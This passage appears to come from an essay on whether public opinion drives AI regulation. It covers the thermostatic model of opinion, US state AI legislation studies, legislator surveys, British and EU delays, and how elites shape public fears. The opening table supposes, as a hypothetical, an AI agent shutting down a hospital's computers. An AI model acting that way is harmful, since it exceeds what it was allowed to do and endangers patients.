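| The legislature requires safety reports | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| An AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| The legislature requires audits and licences | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Demand is the same in the first and third rows, so a poll that measures only whether people think there is too little regulation would show no difference. But the public wants much stricter rules after the hospital incident than it did at the start. In the last row, there is no longer a majority for more regulation because people have what they wanted. An opponent of the rules could easily mistake this for a backlash.

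Wlezien tested the model on American defence spending and five social programmes. He measured R by subtracting the share of people who said the government spent too much from the share who said it spent too little. As Congress voted more money for a purpose, public demand for further increases fell. He chose spending because Congress sets it every year in dollars. AI rules have no unit like dollars, so researchers would first have to agree on how to score their strictness.

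Public demand for AI rules can still be measured with Wlezien's method. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much, a difference of 60 points. The difference had been 57 points in February and March, and the rise is small enough to be due to chance. The model predicts that demand will fall after governments act, but there was no sign of a fall, although California's law was already in force and New York had completed its own in March.

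One explanation is that alarming news made people want stricter rules as fast as states passed them. Another is that most people never heard about the state laws, or were thinking of the federal government when they answered. Wlezien expected the thermostatic effect only where news about policy reaches the public. He added that politicians have little reason to give people what they want if nobody notices. On this view, a state legislator who passes an AI safety law can expect little reward at the next election.

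### Which states passed AI laws before ChatGPT

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and August 2022, only 27 of which were enacted. Both Democratic and Republican states were among the early adopters. For example, Colorado barred insurers from using discriminatory algorithms, and Utah brought universities and companies together to develop AI.

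The researchers then looked for what made a state more or less likely to adopt an AI law in a given year:

| Factor | Link with adopting an AI law |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | Less likely |
| Higher national inflation | Less likely |
| A larger share of the American economy | More likely, on weak evidence |
| Democrats in full control of state government | More likely, on weak evidence |
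| A later year | More likely |
| Governor's party, legislators' average ideology, Donald Trump's share of the vote | No clear link |
| Income, education, a neighbouring state's example | No clear link |

None of these factors directly measures what residents thought about AI. Parinandi and colleagues discuss public opinion only when they interpret their results. They suggest that voters see AI as destroying jobs, and that legislators therefore avoid the subject when unemployment is high.

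That could explain why a legislature would put off a bill to promote AI. It is less convincing for bills that restrain AI, which ought to be more popular when people fear for their jobs. Another possible explanation is the pandemic, which raised unemployment and cut short many legislative sessions in 2020. The result for inflation is weaker still. The researchers used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it can't explain why one state acted and another didn't.

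The data on individual votes are more informative. On bills to protect consumers from AI, a Democratic legislator had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting yes, compared with 84% for a Republican. There was no clear party gap on other AI bills, most of which aimed at economic growth. Party-line voting also increased faster on AI than on other subjects.

### What legislators think, and whom they hear

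Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked state legislators for their own views in late 2021 and early 2022. Only 129 offices in 44 states replied, about 2% of those invited, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators. Some 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed more about how to do it and about particular uses:

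| Legislator's view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |

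The last row is striking because job loss is now the public's most commonly reported fear about AI. In 2022, few of the legislators who answered thought automation would do more harm than good, though legislators may have changed their minds since ChatGPT was released.

Legislators also ranked seven sources of advice on AI. Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did and were somewhat more interested in hearing from the public. Democrats preferred academics, the federal government and international bodies. On ethical questions, both parties ranked academics second on average.

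Jacobson and colleagues then followed four laws through committee hearings and votes. Organised interests were prominent in several of them:

- **Idaho, 2019.** A bill required openness about the tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the tools threatened, was central to drafting it. When opponents disputed that the tools were racially biased, the Republican sponsor dropped a requirement to prove that they weren't and kept the one on openness. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.
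- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a law making employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
- **Colorado, 2021.** Insurance and business groups testified against a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, while civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. It passed on a party-line vote.
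- **Colorado, 2022.** A bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

The researchers conclude that the parties cooperate when AI seems to pose a new problem, such as decisions nobody can inspect, and divide when a bill involves an old dispute, such as racial discrimination. Advocates can use this by choosing which existing policy area to attach a bill to, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Their account fits the later Illinois law on frontier models, which passed almost unanimously and deals with catastrophic risk, an issue that wasn't associated with either party.

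These cases show that a legislature can regulate AI without much public pressure. The hearings took place before most people had used a chatbot, and the witnesses who shaped the bills were mostly experts or representatives of organisations. Because the cases are all laws that passed, they offer little evidence about why other bills failed.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz and colleagues (2025) found that support for government regulation of AI among the local officials they surveyed rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Democrats were more supportive in both years, but many Republicans moved towards regulation. Public concern rose sharply over roughly the same period. Officials may have been responding to their voters, but they may also have been reacting to the same news and chatbots as voters were.

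### State opinion and state laws

If public opinion drives AI law, states whose residents want more regulation should pass more of it. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this by comparing opinion on AI in each state with that state's bills or legislators' votes.

Much of the material for such a study exists. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* covers every AI bill that states introduced from January 2023 to October 2025, and Kim's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, analyses state bills dating back to 2017. For public opinion, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports survey results from almost 6,200 Americans, with separate samples in six states. A larger project surveyed all 50 states.

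The 50-state survey gives little evidence that the most worried states pass the strictest laws. According to Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI*, residents of Missouri and Washington felt most strongly that there was too little oversight, while those of New York and Tennessee worried most about the government going too far. Yet New York has one of the three state laws on frontier models, and Missouri and Washington have none. The differences between states may be small, and a single comparison can't rule out an effect of opinion. But New York's law probably owes more to determined sponsors and a Democratic-controlled legislature than to unusual public demand.

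### Britain and the European Union

The American system gives opponents of a law many chances to block it. Britain's has fewer, so its delay in passing an AI law is harder to blame on institutions. The Labour Party won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Polls had found that most people thought the government was doing too little, but Labour put off its bill after taking office.

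In June 2025, British ministers said they were delaying AI legislation because they wanted a more comprehensive law that would also cover copyright, the subject of a bitter dispute between AI companies and artists. Press reports earlier that year said ministers also wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration and feared that a strict law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government therefore put growth and its relations with Washington ahead of a popular law it could have passed, and voters gave it little reason to think the delay would lose it an election.

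The EU already had an AI law, the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply from August 2026. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of Europeans said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The EU has since delayed the high-risk rules by more than a year. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the regulatory burden on European businesses, dozens of which had publicly asked for a pause.

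The missing standards were a problem, since a company can't easily prove it meets a requirement nobody has specified. But the Commission could have kept the deadline and enforced the rules gently at first. It instead chose the delay businesses had asked for. The delay also offers a test of Wlezien's model. It reduced the amount of policy, so Europeans' demand for more regulation should rise if they noticed.

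### How leaders and campaigners shape public fears

Leaders and campaigners may also create the opinion that governments seem to follow. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found that the content of television news accounted for much of the change in Americans' policy preferences from one survey to the next. Commentators, experts and popular presidents moved opinion towards their own positions, but unpopular presidents did not. Interest groups tended to push opinion away from theirs.

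People now get their news from many more sources, but the results offer some clues about AI. Experts such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of disaster since 2023, and their warnings could well have raised public concern. The finding on interest groups suggests that advertising by AI companies could do them more harm than good, as South Carolina's Republican Senate candidate found when her opponent made an issue of her backers.

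Party leaders may have influenced opinion too. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023 but less worried by June 2026. In between, Trump returned to office and made American leadership in AI a priority. The shift fits research cited by Hatz and colleagues showing that people often adopt their party leaders' positions.

However, most Republicans still want more regulation of AI, even though Trump opposes it. He may have made his supporters less anxious about AI without persuading them that companies should be left alone.

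AI companies also spread some of the fear. Their executives have signed warnings about extinction and called for slower AI development. They may sincerely believe the warnings, but a company also benefits if people think its product is very powerful, or if the resulting rules are easier for it to meet than for its rivals. The debate therefore doesn't divide neatly between worried citizens and industry.

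Campaign groups use polls both to measure opinion and to influence it. The AI Policy Institute surveys voters about AI and says it also educates them about the need for public oversight, while a sister organisation promotes policies to legislators. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against big technology companies, targeted a single congressman, Jay Obernolte of California, with a poll of his constituents. It reported that 56% opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk and 43% would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured weakening them.

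Such a poll may accurately describe how people answered. But few constituents would have known about the congressman's efforts before the pollster mentioned them, and the word "weaken" made those efforts sound bad. If he changed his position, public opinion would have played a part, but only after a campaign group had chosen the question, paid for the poll and made sure he saw the results.

### Whether officials should follow opinion on technical matters

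Many people doubt that officials should follow the public on a subject as complicated as AI. Similar doubts go back to the framers of the US Constitution, who, according to Quirk and Hinchliffe's *The Rising Hegemony of Mass Opinion*, feared an "excess of democracy" and designed much of the document to prevent one.

Few voters could say whether a law should apply to models trained with 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁶, and their answers on California's SB 1047 changed greatly depending on how polls described the bill. Popular measures also may not work well. Watermarks address a common fear of fakes, but people can usually remove them. A law passed mainly because it polls well may reassure the public without making anyone safer. Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because he thought it could give such false reassurance. Public attention also follows the news, and a serious risk may not make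 headlines until it is too late.

AI policy involves choices about values as well as facts. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but their training doesn't entitle them to decide how much of that risk other people should bear, or how many jobs are worth losing for cheaper services. Gilens and Page argue that ordinary citizens collectively know their own values and interests fairly well, and that experts do not always put the common good before their own interests. The second point applies especially to AI because many of the people who know most about the technology work for the companies that sell it.

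The public trusts independent experts more than companies to regulate AI, so an official who lets independent specialists set the testing standards is doing roughly what voters want. Officials have strong reasons not to follow public opinion on thresholds and test methods, but much weaker reasons to disregard it on whether anyone outside the company should check the tests at all, because people can judge that without knowing how a model works.

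Some questions involve both kinds of judgement. A pause in development might prevent a disaster or delay a cure, and nobody can give the public reliable odds for either. Polls about the danger alone don't show what people would choose after weighing it against the benefits.

### Evidence that would show a causal effect

To tell whether opinion changes AI law, researchers would need to know what people in each state or district wanted before legislators took a position. National polls are too small for this. Annenberg's sample of 1,320 would give about 26 people per state if evenly spread, with a margin of error of roughly 19 points. In a useful survey, researchers would ask several hundred people in every state the same neutral questions at least once a year, including how much AI affects their vote.

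Researchers could then check whether states where demand rose were more likely to pass AI laws afterwards. They would have to account for party control, lobbying, campaign money and alarming events. As in the drone example, it would also help to know whether legislators in close seats changed their positions more than those in safe seats, and whether politicians had made up their minds before public opinion changed.

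An experiment could give a clearer answer. Suppose 400 state legislators are about to vote on a bill requiring AI audits. Researchers poll every district with balanced wording and send the results to half of the legislators, chosen at random. In districts where most people want audits, 70% of the legislators who received the results vote for the bill, compared with 55% of those who did not. In districts where most people oppose audits, legislators who received the results are less likely to vote for the bill than those who did not. Because the researchers chose the recipients at random, lobbying or a news event would be unlikely to explain these differences.

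This experiment would still measure only the effect of telling legislators what their constituents think. If most legislators already knew, it would find little or no difference, even if public opinion had shaped their votes. It would also miss bills that never reach a vote, which are the great majority of AI bills in Congress.
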